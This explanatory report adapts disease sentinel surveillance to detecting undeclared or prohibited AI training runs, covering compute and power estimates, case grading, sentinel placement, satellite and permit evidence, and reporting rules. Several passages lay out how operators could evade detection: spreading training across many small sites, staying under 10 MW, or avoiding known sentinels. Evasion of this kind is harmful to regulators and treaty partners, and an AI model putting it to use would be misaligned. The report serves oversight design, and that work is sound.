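# Designing sentinel networks to detect covert AI training runs

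## How sentinel surveillance works and what it would mean for AI

A sentinel network is a set of chosen sites, companies or people that watch for a defined event and report it to a central body, which decides what to do next. Doctors and vets have used such networks for decades to track disease without examining every patient or animal. A similar network might help governments detect covert training runs, which are large AI training runs that the operator was required to declare but didn't, or that a law or treaty prohibited. No such network for AI appears to be operating, so most of the evidence on how one would perform comes from health, and some of it applies poorly to AI.

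The word "sentinel" comes from the Latin *sentire*, to feel, according to Racloz, Griot and Stärk's review of veterinary practice, *Sentinel surveillance systems with special focus on vector-borne diseases*. In human medicine, the longest experience with sentinel surveillance is in influenza. The World Health Organization's laboratory network has tracked the virus since 1952, according to its interim global standards for influenza surveillance (WHO, 2012). General practices in England and Wales have reported weekly counts of respiratory illness since January 1967, and by 2008 they covered about 1.7% of the population, according to *Assessing Optimal Target Populations for Influenza Vaccination Programmes*. The French network, Sentinelles, dates from 1984. In 2017 it included 458 of the country's 61,535 general practitioners, or 0.8%, according to *Influenza epidemics observed in primary care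 from 1984 to 2017 in France*.

### Influenza monitoring in the United States

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs ILINet, a network of about 4,000 outpatient clinics and practices. Each week, they report how many patients came with influenza-like illness, split by age group, and how many came for any reason. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* defines influenza-like illness as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) together with a cough or a sore throat. This is the network's case definition, the written test for whether an observation counts. It requires no laboratory result, so any clinic can apply it, but it also includes many patients with other infections. CDC can accept this because about 400 laboratories separately report how many samples they tested and how many contained influenza.

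CDC uses the count of all visits and the count of visits for flu-like illness to calculate the percentage of visits that are for flu-like illness. It weights this percentage by state population and compares it with a baseline, which is 3.1% for the 2025–26 season. The baseline is the average percentage in the quiet weeks of the last three seasons plus two standard deviations, a margin that ordinary week-to-week variation seldom exceeds. Each region also has its own baseline. A reading of 4% would be twice the baseline in Iowa's region (2.0%) but below the baseline in New York's (4.5%). For severe illness, a hospital network counts admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza in over 90 counties across 14 states. Those counties contain about a tenth of the US population.

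Requiring doctors to report every case of a disease does not ensure that they do. North Carolina has this requirement for dozens of diseases. *Completeness of Communicable Disease Reporting, North Carolina, USA, 1995–1997 and 2000–2006* (Sickbert-Bennett, Weber and colleagues, 2011) identified patients at eight large health care systems whose diagnosis codes indicated a reportable disease, then looked for them in the state's records. In 2000–2006 the state had received fewer than half the cases for 49 of 53 diseases. It had received about 20% of whooping cough cases and about 21% of cases of meningococcal disease, which requires health officials to act at once. The median health care system reported 8% of its cases and the best about 30%. Reporting was still poor, but probably somewhat better than these figures suggest, because diagnosis codes contain mistakes. For example, the codes implied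 nine cases of smallpox, a disease eradicated decades earlier.

According to CDC's *Guidelines for Evaluating Surveillance Systems* (1988), a system with low sensitivity, meaning one that misses most cases, can still track a trend as long as its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. Sparse reporting from all facilities is unlikely to stay constant. Publicity about a disease, or a new test for it, raises the number of reports even when the disease has not become more common, and nobody can tell the difference from the counts. A few hundred committed clinics with training and a known number of visits give a steadier measure for less money. WHO holds that systems that try to collect data from all facilities generally yield no more information than a well-designed sentinel system, though it limits that claim to common conditions.

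Sentinel networks depend on voluntary work by busy clinicians, and ECDC's *Integrated respiratory virus surveillance guidance for the EU/EEA* (2026), from the European Union's disease control agency, warns that changes in participation, motivation or workload can disrupt them. The volunteers may also be unrepresentative of clinicians in general. French sentinel doctors were more likely than their colleagues to be men, saw slightly more patients, and were clustered in some parts of the country.

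### Training runs and who takes part in them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To make one, a developer adjusts billions of numerical parameters over and over until the model predicts its training data well, and then trains it further on tasks with feedback. All of this is arithmetic. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for the main phase of training is

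total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of text that the model processes. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens, would need about 10²⁶ FLOP.

A specialised AI chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second (a round number for illustration; newer chips do more) would need about 7,900 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 of these chips. Because the chips have to exchange results constantly, they normally sit in one data centre or in a few with fast links between them. Together they draw as much electricity as a town. Detection may be possible because this much processing power, or "compute", is hard to assemble without suppliers, utilities and staff noticing something.

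A single training run can involve several parties. The developer designs and trains the model. The operator owns or runs the data centre. A cloud provider rents out computing time, usually in data centres it operates, and the customer who rents it is the tenant. A developer that trains in its own data centre is also the operator, and outside companies may have no record of the work. When the developer rents instead, the cloud provider has billing records and chip counts but may know little about what the tenant is computing.

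A regulator would want to hear of an undeclared run because it can only ask for safety tests or security measures on runs it has heard of. After training ends, anyone who holds the finished model can copy it like any other file, so late news leaves fewer options. Treaty partners have a further reason. If two states agree to cap the size of training runs, each has an interest in keeping to the cap only while it believes that the other does, and a state that suspects a secret run abroad has a motive to start one at home. A credible means of detection would help hold such an agreement together even in years when nobody cheats. (Some undeclared runs will be plain mistakes by firms that misjudged the size of a job. Whoever receives the reports has to be able to tell those from concealment.)

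### Measuring how well a network detects

Epidemiologists judge surveillance with a two-by-two table. This one uses invented numbers and assumes that five of 1,000 large computing jobs in a year are covert training runs.

| | Covert run | Innocent job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 945 | 946 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the network detects, here 4 out of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of innocent jobs that it does not flag, here 945 out of 995, or about 95%; the remaining 5% is the false-alarm rate. The base rate is the share of all monitored jobs that are real cases, here 0.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real, here 4 out of 54, or about 7%.

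That last figure is low because innocent jobs outnumber covert ones by about 200 to one. More than nine alarms in ten are false, even though both error rates look respectable. If 300 of the 1,000 jobs were covert, the same network would flag 240 of them along with 35 innocent jobs, and its positive predictive value would be 87%. Medical data can fall between these extremes, as in a review cited by CDC that confirmed 903 strokes among 1,604 patients admitted to seven hospitals with a stroke-related diagnosis, a positive predictive value of 56%.

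The table leaves out timeliness, the delay between the start of a case and its detection. CDC's example is shigellosis, a bowel infection. Health officials typically heard of a case 11 days after the first symptoms, by which time the patient could have infected others, who could have infected more people. An 11-day delay would be excellent for a training run that lasts three months. A six-month delay would be too long to stop that run, though detection might still help to penalise it.

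### Where the influenza comparison fails

ILINet works because influenza is common. If a network covers a share *f* of the places where cases turn up, and *n* cases fall among those places at random, the chance that at least one case reaches a sentinel is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At the French coverage of 0.8%, a sentinel network has a more than 99.9% chance of seeing at least one case if there are 1,000, and about a 55% chance if there are 100. If there is only one case, the chance is 0.8%, even if the sentinel recognises every case it meets. A health agency wants the trend, so it loses nothing when a particular patient goes to a clinic outside the network. But a regulator or a treaty partner may need to detect a single training run.

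The formula also assumes that cases fall at random. People with influenza go to the doctor because they want help, but someone planning a forbidden training run chooses the site, the supplier and the staff, and will avoid known sentinels where possible. A network that covered half of all data centres might therefore have no chance of detecting that run. An incomplete disease network can still track trends if its sensitivity stays constant. Investigators could not assume this for AI, so a drop in reports might mean fewer covert runs or better concealment. Sentinels for AI would have to sit at points that a large run cannot easily avoid, rather than at a representative sample of sites.

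Public health authorities also distinguish routine sentinel surveillance from the rapid detection of new threats. In its 2012 standards, WHO stated that routine sentinel surveillance was not meant to detect new influenza strains rapidly. For that, it called for a very sensitive system with wide participation, built on a list of signal events that people must report at once, a clear route for the reports and a team to investigate them. WHO has since replaced those standards with *Implementing the integrated sentinel surveillance of influenza and other respiratory viruses*. In the United States, ILINet tracks ordinary influenza, while human infection with a novel influenza A virus has been a nationally notifiable condition since 2007. ECDC likewise recommends using "event-based" surveillance, the systematic sifting of unstructured reports from many sources, alongside the weekly counts because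 it picks up signals sooner and misses fewer.

### Closer relatives: new pathogens and sentinel herds

China set up a system of this second sort in 2004 to find emerging respiratory diseases. Hospitals were to report any pneumonia of unknown cause that met four criteria: fever above 38°C, signs of pneumonia on an X-ray, a low or normal white blood cell count, and no improvement after three to five days of antimicrobial treatment. The system has found human infections with several new avian influenza viruses. Xiang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot*, checked how much it missed. For three months, trained officers reviewed admission records every day in two hospitals in Anhui Province. They found 335 patients who met the definition, none of whom the hospitals had reported to the national system. In 76% of follow-up interviews, the responsible clinician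 had not known that the system existed, and in 53% the clinician had not understood the definition. One case was passed through the hospital's committees to the local health authority, but went no further after a negative influenza test.

Full reporting would have worked no better. Laboratories tested 311 of the patients and found 18 with seasonal influenza and none with avian influenza. Xiang and colleagues estimate that full reporting from China's more than 20,000 hospitals would bring in hundreds of thousands of cases a year, far more than investigators could handle. A smaller overload occurred during the 2013 outbreak of H7N9 avian influenza, when the authorities let clinicians report without committee approval. They received 1,118 cases in five weeks, compared with 1,016 in the ten weeks before, ran short of laboratory capacity and went back to the old procedure. A network for detecting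 covert training runs faces both dangers. Its sentinels may never learn that they are sentinels, and if they did, a loose case definition would produce more reports than investigators could handle.

Sentinel networks can capture more cases with effort. A Thai programme for severe pneumonia captured about 6% of eligible cases in 2012 and 18% by 2014, and *Enhanced surveillance for severe pneumonia, Thailand 2010–2015* lists dedicated contact persons in hospitals among the likely reasons for the increase. Detection also depends on alert individuals. According to *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19*, most outbreaks come to light when clinicians notice an unusual pattern. In December 2019, for example, doctors in Wuhan reported several patients with unexplained pneumonia who all worked at one seafood market.

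Animal health offers a model for showing that something is absent. A sentinel herd is a group of animals at a known location that vets test repeatedly for one infection. Racloz and colleagues distinguish herds that measure an existing disease from herds that give early warning in a region still free of it. Early-warning herds should be placed where the disease is most likely to enter, because missing its first arrival would defeat the purpose of the system and could have serious consequences for the whole country. The animals have to be susceptible to the infection and show a measurable response, preferably a clearer one than other species would. Repeated negative tests are evidence that the region is free of infection only if the animals could have reacted to it. For diseases that insects carry, the review advises trapping the insects too, as Australia does for bluetongue, which midges spread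 among livestock. The nearest equivalent for AI would be tracking chips as well as training runs.

Sentinel herds are a closer analogy for detecting covert training than influenza clinics are, but developers hiding a training run could learn where the sentinels are and avoid them, which midges cannot do. No disease programme has had to detect a pathogen that deliberately evades surveillance, so we cannot use medical data to estimate how far performance would fall.

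### Earlier work on AI incidents

Some researchers have already applied epidemiology to AI for a different purpose, which is to track harms from systems in use. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort each kind of harm, such as crashes of self-driving cars or fraud with faked video or audio, into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". They start from the observation that a raw count of incidents combines how often harm happens per use, how much people use the system, and how readily people report the harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates the same three factors, using chatbots and self-harm as a test case.

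The self-driving case is a warning about relying on voluntary data. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions, and these reports provide an independent check on a public database built from news stories. Abraham and colleagues found that phases inferred statistically from the database agreed with the mandatory reports little better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Experts who read the same data did recover shifts that the statistics missed. Incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the database, longer than the 90-day training run in the example above.

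These methods start from published reports of harm. A covert training run may harm no one while it lasts, and the people behind it try to keep it out of the news. There would usually be no public reports of such a run, so there would be no data to correct for reporting delay or media attention.

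## Deciding what to look for and where to place sentinels

A sentinel network for AI would need a case definition as plain as the CDC's for influenza-like illness. Its designers would need to write that definition before choosing sites, because it determines who could notice a case. Laws and draft treaties set their limits in FLOP, which electricity companies and building inspectors can't observe, so someone first has to convert those limits into chips, days and megawatts.

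### From FLOP to megawatts

Take a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's law on frontier models, and Nvidia's H100, a chip so familiar in this field that researchers count other hardware in "H100-equivalents". At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second used earlier, which is about 40% of an H100's rated speed, 30,000 of these chips deliver 1.2 × 10¹⁹, and the run takes

10²⁶ ÷ (1.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days.

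10²⁶ FLOP is about 2.9 million H100-days. An investigator who learns how many H100s a site holds can divide 2.9 million by that number to find how many days the site would need to reach the limit.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kW per chip, including its share of the server. At that rate, 30,000 chips draw about 39 MW. To estimate a whole site's power from its servers' power, Epoch AI, a research group that maps AI data centres, adds 14% for other computing equipment and then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overheads at peak. By this method, the site needs 53 to 62 MW.

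A chip from Nvidia's later GB200 generation has about 2.3 times the rated speed of an H100 and draws roughly 2.1 kW, including other computing equipment. The same run then needs fewer than half as many chips and over a third less power. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a tenth as many chips and a tenth as much power.

| Run | Chip | Chips needed to finish in 96 days | Power for computing equipment | Power for whole site |
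|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | H100 | 30,000 | 44 MW | 53–62 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | GB200 generation | 13,300 | 28 MW | 33–39 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | H100 | 3,000 | 4.4 MW | 5–6 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | GB200 generation | 1,330 | 2.8 MW | 3–4 MW |

Real runs may go faster. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed above. At the same 40% efficiency, the 96-day run would finish in 48 days, and a network that collected reports every quarter might detect it only after it had ended.

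The operator can also train more slowly, and this matters more. When AI is advancing quickly, very long runs make little sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods will end up with a better model. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that the longest practical run is about four and a half months at today's pace of progress, and about 740 days under an agreement that slowed progress sharply. In 740 days, 3,900 H100s at a 7 or 8 MW site could complete 10²⁶ FLOP. An agreement that worked would therefore give operators more reason than they have now to hide long training runs at small sites.

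### Suspected, probable and confirmed cases

WHO's *Global Epidemiological Surveillance Standards for Influenza* (2013, since replaced) describes the trade-off involved in every case definition. A broader definition catches more of the real cases but also means testing more people who have something else. A network looking for a single run can't risk the misses that come with a narrow definition, but it also can't investigate everything that a broad one brings in, as China found with unexplained pneumonia.

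Grading the cases can avoid this problem. A report enters at a low grade on weak evidence and moves to a higher one only when the evidence improves. No regulator appears to have adopted grades for training runs, so the grades below are only an illustration and assume a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Grade | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | One report of undeclared capacity that could reach the limit within two years | A utility supplies a steady 12 MW to a building that appears in no declaration |
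| Probable | Two sources, neither of which relied on the other, indicate enough chips and enough days, and the innocent explanations have failed | A seller's records show 6,000 H100s going to the same address, and investigators have ruled out cryptocurrency mining |
| Confirmed | Records, an inspection or the operator's own admission establish that an undeclared run passed the limit | Inspectors find the training logs |

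With a two-year window, the threshold for a suspected case is about 7 MW for a site full of H100s. A careful drafter would set it lower to allow for measurement error. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 5 MW may well draw 7 MW.

The definition must also specify what counts as one run. If each building or stage of training counts separately, an operator can stay under the limit by dividing the work. The definition also needs a list of innocent explanations for investigators to check. The most common will be inference, which means running finished models for users and can occupy the same chips in the same buildings. The size of a site can't distinguish training from inference, but power readings may help. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a meter outside the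 chips can detect training hidden in a declared inference workload.

### The smallest run a network could promise to find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the methods for finding hidden data centres stop working below about 10 MW. The computers at a 10 MW site would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they usually need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which stand out on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. At 1 MW, the operator can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW, the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary-looking air conditioning.

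The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. It comes from one satellite-image classifier, which recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but electricity records also get harder to use at smaller sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Millions of mid-size commercial customers also typically draw about 0.1 MW. Even large loads can have other explanations. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 MW, and they run day and night as a training cluster does.

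By Epoch AI's formulas, a site just under 10 MW would hold about 5,000 H100s. (Koopmanschap and Barten estimate 10,000, because they allow only about 1 kW per chip.) Five thousand H100s would take 19 months to complete 10²⁶ FLOP and two months to complete 10²⁵. With chips of the GB200 generation, the times fall to about 11 months and five weeks. On present evidence, then, a network's designers could reasonably promise to look for 10²⁶-FLOP runs by developers in a hurry, but not for 10²⁵-FLOP runs.

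All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines unusual sites, including the seabed.

Research that reduces the compute needed for training can be done on far smaller clusters than these. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Scher calls clusters of this size, equivalent to a single server, "effectively undetectable". Some ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers who want to be sure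 of an idea need more chips. A sentinel network might detect them at that stage, but it could not restrict the ideas themselves.

Efficiency gains also bring the runs that matter closer to the limit of detection. Rahman uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given result in the main phase of training falls by a factor of three each year, and Scher and Thiergart put the yearly gain in chip performance per watt at about 1.6 times. If both trends held for two years, the power needed to reproduce a given model would fall by a factor of (3 × 1.6)² ≈ 23, so a site that needs 53 to 62 MW today would need between 2 and 3 MW. An agreement that restricted research would slow these gains, but regulators would still have to lower the FLOP limit over time, and each reduction would extend it to smaller sites, which are harder for sentinels to detect.

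### Training spread over many sites

The calculations so far are for a run at a single site with fast links between the chips. Newer methods let separate groups of chips train independently for a while and then average their changes to the model. This needs far less communication, so an ordinary internet connection may be enough.

Rahman built a simulator to find out how large a training run someone could carry out without registering any hardware. The strictest proposed registration rule, in the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starts at 16 H100-equivalents. By keeping every group of chips below that threshold, the simulated developer could pass 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion.

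The largest of these figures overstates the danger somewhat. Scattered chips train less efficiently, and each group can hold only a small model, which the developer must train for longer than is ideal. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶-FLOP distributed run would produce a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would also need about 4,700 sites. The figure is a long extrapolation too, since the largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 200 times less. The 10²⁵-FLOP run is more worrying. It needs only a few dozen sites, costs about three times as much as using one data centre, and is equivalent to an ordinary run with nearly two thirds as much compute.

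Rahman rejects two countermeasures that might seem obvious. Capping the bandwidth of internet connections would burden everybody, and monitoring traffic would achieve little, because the traffic is encrypted and no heavier than a household's. The paper recommends these instead:

- a registry of AI chips, with a way to verify where each chip is;
- rewards and protection for whistleblowers;
- a registration rule that counts memory as well as speed, starting at 1,280 gigabytes, which is what 16 H100s carry;
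- inspections at short notice, and financial investigation of large hardware purchases.

The memory rule would force an evader to run about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵-FLOP run by roughly half. Chips already in use can't verify their location in the way Rahman has in mind, which will weaken the registry for years. Rahman rates the registry and the whistleblower programme as highly effective against companies and other private groups, but against a state, rates the registry as only moderately effective and the whistleblower programme as weak.

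Spreading a run across many sites changes which sentinels are useful. Each site becomes too small for a satellite or a utility to pick out, but the number of purchases, leases and installers goes up. A network that includes hardware sellers and technicians therefore has more chances to hear of a run that watching buildings alone would miss.

### How health networks choose their sites

Under WHO's influenza standards, a sentinel site should be feasible to run, the country should be able to sustain it, and its patients should be representative of the population. Indonesia applied these criteria in 2013, when it set up a network for severe respiratory infections and had 2,165 hospitals to choose from. Officials considered only 50 public hospitals with experience of earlier surveillance systems. They dropped those with a poor record of reporting, which left 20, and then allowed no more than two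 per region, which left eight. Teams visited all eight with a checklist. Each site cost about $40,000 a year and the budget covered six, while two of the eight hospitals were reluctant to take part.

This is a sensible way to get reports that keep coming, but it doesn't take into account how much each hospital adds to what the others can already detect, and researchers have criticised health networks for that omission. *How many suffice?* (Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues, 2013) says that American influenza surveillance often relies on "networks of convenience". The study tested Iowa's 19 volunteer sites against two million insurance records from eight influenza seasons. A better-chosen network of 17 sites would have detected the same share of cases, and Iowa could have tracked the start, peak and end of the season with 59% fewer sites. *Balancing Human Mobility and Health Care Coverage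 in Sentinel Surveillance* (2025) proposed moving surveillance from 108 of Brazil's 199 sentinel municipalities to others, so that the network would cover every Indigenous health district and the main travel routes.

Feasibility and sustainability matter just as much for AI, but representativeness matters less when a network has to find a single run. Iowa could time an epidemic with eight or so sites because influenza reaches all of them, so its saving wouldn't carry over to AI. Indonesia could drop its two reluctant hospitals without much loss, but a data centre operator that declines to take part may be the one that most needs watching.

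### Choosing sites by what each one adds

There are too many possible networks to try them all. Iowa had 117 candidate sites, and there are more than 10²¹ ways to choose 19 of them. The standard shortcut is greedy selection, which starts with the site that covers the most and then repeatedly adds the site that contributes the most *new* coverage.

The method has a guarantee, provided that adding a site never reduces coverage and that returns diminish. Write F(S) for the coverage of a set of sites S. Returns diminish if, whenever a network T contains all the sites in S and perhaps others,

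F(S with x added) − F(S) ≥ F(T with x added) − F(T)

for any further site x. In words, a new site adds at least as much to a small network as to a larger one that includes it. *Social Sensor Placement in Large Scale Networks* (2013) credits the resulting guarantee to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher in 1978: greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

To prove this, suppose the best network of *k* sites covers an amount M, and the greedy network so far falls short of M by some gap. Adding all *k* of the best sites would close the gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/*k* of it alone. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/*k* of the gap. After *k* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of M, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

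A small example shows why the coverage a sentinel adds matters more than its total coverage. Suppose a country's AI computing capacity is divided into ten equal blocks. Sentinel A can observe blocks 1 to 5, B blocks 2 to 5, C blocks 6 to 8, and D only block 9. The budget allows three sentinels. The three largest, A, B and C, together cover blocks 1 to 8, or 80%. Greedy selection starts with A, adds C for three new blocks, and then picks D over B because B covers nothing that A doesn't, which brings coverage to 90%.

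*Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks* (Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers, 2012) found the same effect in Texas. It compared networks by how well their reports predicted hospital admissions across the state. Building a network by adding, at each step, the clinic that most improved the prediction worked much better than starting with the most densely populated places. Influenza rises and falls together in the big Texan cities, so a clinic in Dallas provides much the same information as one in San Antonio. Only two of the first ten clinics chosen this way were in major population centres.

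But overlap is wasteful only if sentinels are reliable. Suppose that each sentinel recognises a run in its blocks with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the run is equally likely to be in any block. A, C and D then detect it with probability 0.9*p*. A, B and C detect it with probability 1.2*p* − 0.4*p*², because two sentinels cover each of blocks 2 to 5. B is the better third choice whenever *p* is below 75%. At 50%, A, B and C detect the run half the time, and A, C and D detect it 45% of the time. Health sentinels often fall far below 75%, as the hospitals in North Carolina and Anhui did, so a planner should maximise the expected chance of detection rather than the area covered. Greedy selection also works for this objective, with the same guarantee.

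A run that uses several providers is more likely to reach a sentinel. If a share *f* of cloud providers are sentinels and a run uses *k* providers at random, the probability that at least one is a sentinel is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ, the same formula as for influenza coverage. With *f* at 0.3, this is 30% for one provider and 83% for five. But each of the five has only 6,000 of the 30,000 chips, which may be an unremarkable order for a large cloud. If the rule required providers to report only customers with 10,000 chips or more, none of them would report the run. The central body would also need reports on smaller customers and a way to recognise that five accounts belong to one developer.

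### When the operator knows where the sentinels are

An operator who knows the placement will train where there is no sentinel. In the ten-block example that is block 10, where the chance of detection is zero however well the other nine blocks are covered. In the cloud example the operator picks providers from the 70% that don't report, so using five of them is as safe as using one. Against such an operator, the most useful figure is the chance of detection in the least-watched place that could hold the run.

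Keeping the list of sentinels secret would help for a while, but it would probably leak through contracts and staff. Random checks don't depend on secrecy, because even an operator who knows the odds can't tell which site the inspectors will visit next. Rahman cites the precedent of the United States and Russia, which inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Suppose the sentinels leave 200 suitable sites unwatched and inspectors visit 18 of them a year at random. The chance of reaching one particular site is about 2% during a three-month run and 17% over two years. With ten visits a month, those figures rise to 14% and 71%.

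Random checks are unlikely to catch a fast run unless there are a great many of them, but they are much better at catching the slow, small runs that other methods miss. Inspectors would do best to make most of their visits to sites without a sentinel, and a few to sites that have one, to check whether it is reporting what it should.

### Who could serve as a sentinel

Building and running a data centre takes many kinds of people. The draft treaty mentions AI researchers, operators, hardware vendors and the technicians who install heating and cooling. The main candidates for sentinels each see a different part of the work.

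| Candidate | What they could notice | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and sellers | Large orders, and where the chips went first | Resale, and how buyers use the chips |
| Cloud providers | A customer that holds thousands of chips for weeks | Runs in a developer's own data centre |
| Utilities | A steady load of several megawatts | Sites that generate their own power |
| Builders and cooling contractors | Far more power and cooling than an ordinary building needs | Who will use the site, and for what |
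| Staff | What the chips are actually doing | Projects elsewhere in the organisation |

Greedy selection would probably begin with the chip makers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require. A handful of sentinels could therefore count nearly every new chip, but they would miss the millions already sold.

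Figures on who owns frontier AI chips are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these but would still leave about a million untraced. The 30,000 chips in the example are 0.15% of the total. Even a register that accounted for 99.9% of all chips would miss about 20,000, enough to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in under five months.

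### What satellites and permits show

Knowing who owns a chip is different from knowing where it is. The best public map of chip locations is Epoch AI's. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By 3 December 2026, its estimated coverage had reached 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

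Researchers usually start from a news story, a company announcement or a database, then look for the site in satellite images. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. Researchers work out the cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, and then the power from the cooling capacity. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Permits are the other main source. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application may list every generator and name the owner.

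Analysts can misjudge a site's power capacity by misidentifying its equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for the building. Using several sources helps. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

Images can also show whether companies' claims are true. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with pictures of the site. The builder said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have neared completion only in August. In Memphis, xAI had been offered permits for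 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site, but photographs from a chartered aeroplane showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

In both cases people already knew where to look. According to the Federation's report, satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, especially small ones, which may occupy ordinary buildings. Clouds can block the view, and a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Epoch AI also expects to miss obscure sites, especially those below 100 MW, and every run in the table of chips and megawatts above falls below that level. Some Amazon data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips yet have no obvious cooling equipment outside. The map also prioritises large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so a building's absence from it is not evidence of concealment.

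The main advantage of watching construction is early warning. The Federation's report says that most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so a building inspector or satellite analyst could raise a question long before any training starts. Satellite images are much less useful once a site is built. They can't show which chips are inside or what they are computing, and Epoch AI often can't tell which company is using a site because the rental agreements are secret. Sharper thermal images may at least show whether a building is running. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across.

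## Compute reporting by developers and chip owners

Requiring the developer or the chips' owner to report to a regulator is the direct way to find out who is using a data centre and what they are training there. Governments have written several such rules since 2023. The rules differ in what people must report (a training run, a cluster of chips or a finished model) and when they must report it. The timing matters a great deal for detecting covert runs, because a report due at a model's release comes after training has ended, and is never due if the developer keeps the model private.

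### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, briefly required companies to tell the US federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe the run, the security around it and the results of their safety tests. The order also required anyone who acquired a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

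The cluster rule required owners to report a cluster only if its theoretical maximum reached 10²⁰ operations per second. That takes roughly 50,000 H100s if 8-bit operations are counted, or 100,000 if 16-bit operations are counted, so the 30,000-chip cluster that can complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 96 days would have been too small. The developer would have had to report the training run, but the government would have had no hardware report to compare with the developer's account.

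In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

### What the laws now on the books require

The European Union comes closest to requiring reports of training. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the think tank Third Way notes that the European Commission can also designate smaller models case by case. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large runs months ahead, so notice should often be due before training ends. But the Act applies to companies that put models on the EU market and generally exempts earlier research and development,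 so a developer that secretly trained a model for its own use would probably not have to notify the Commission.

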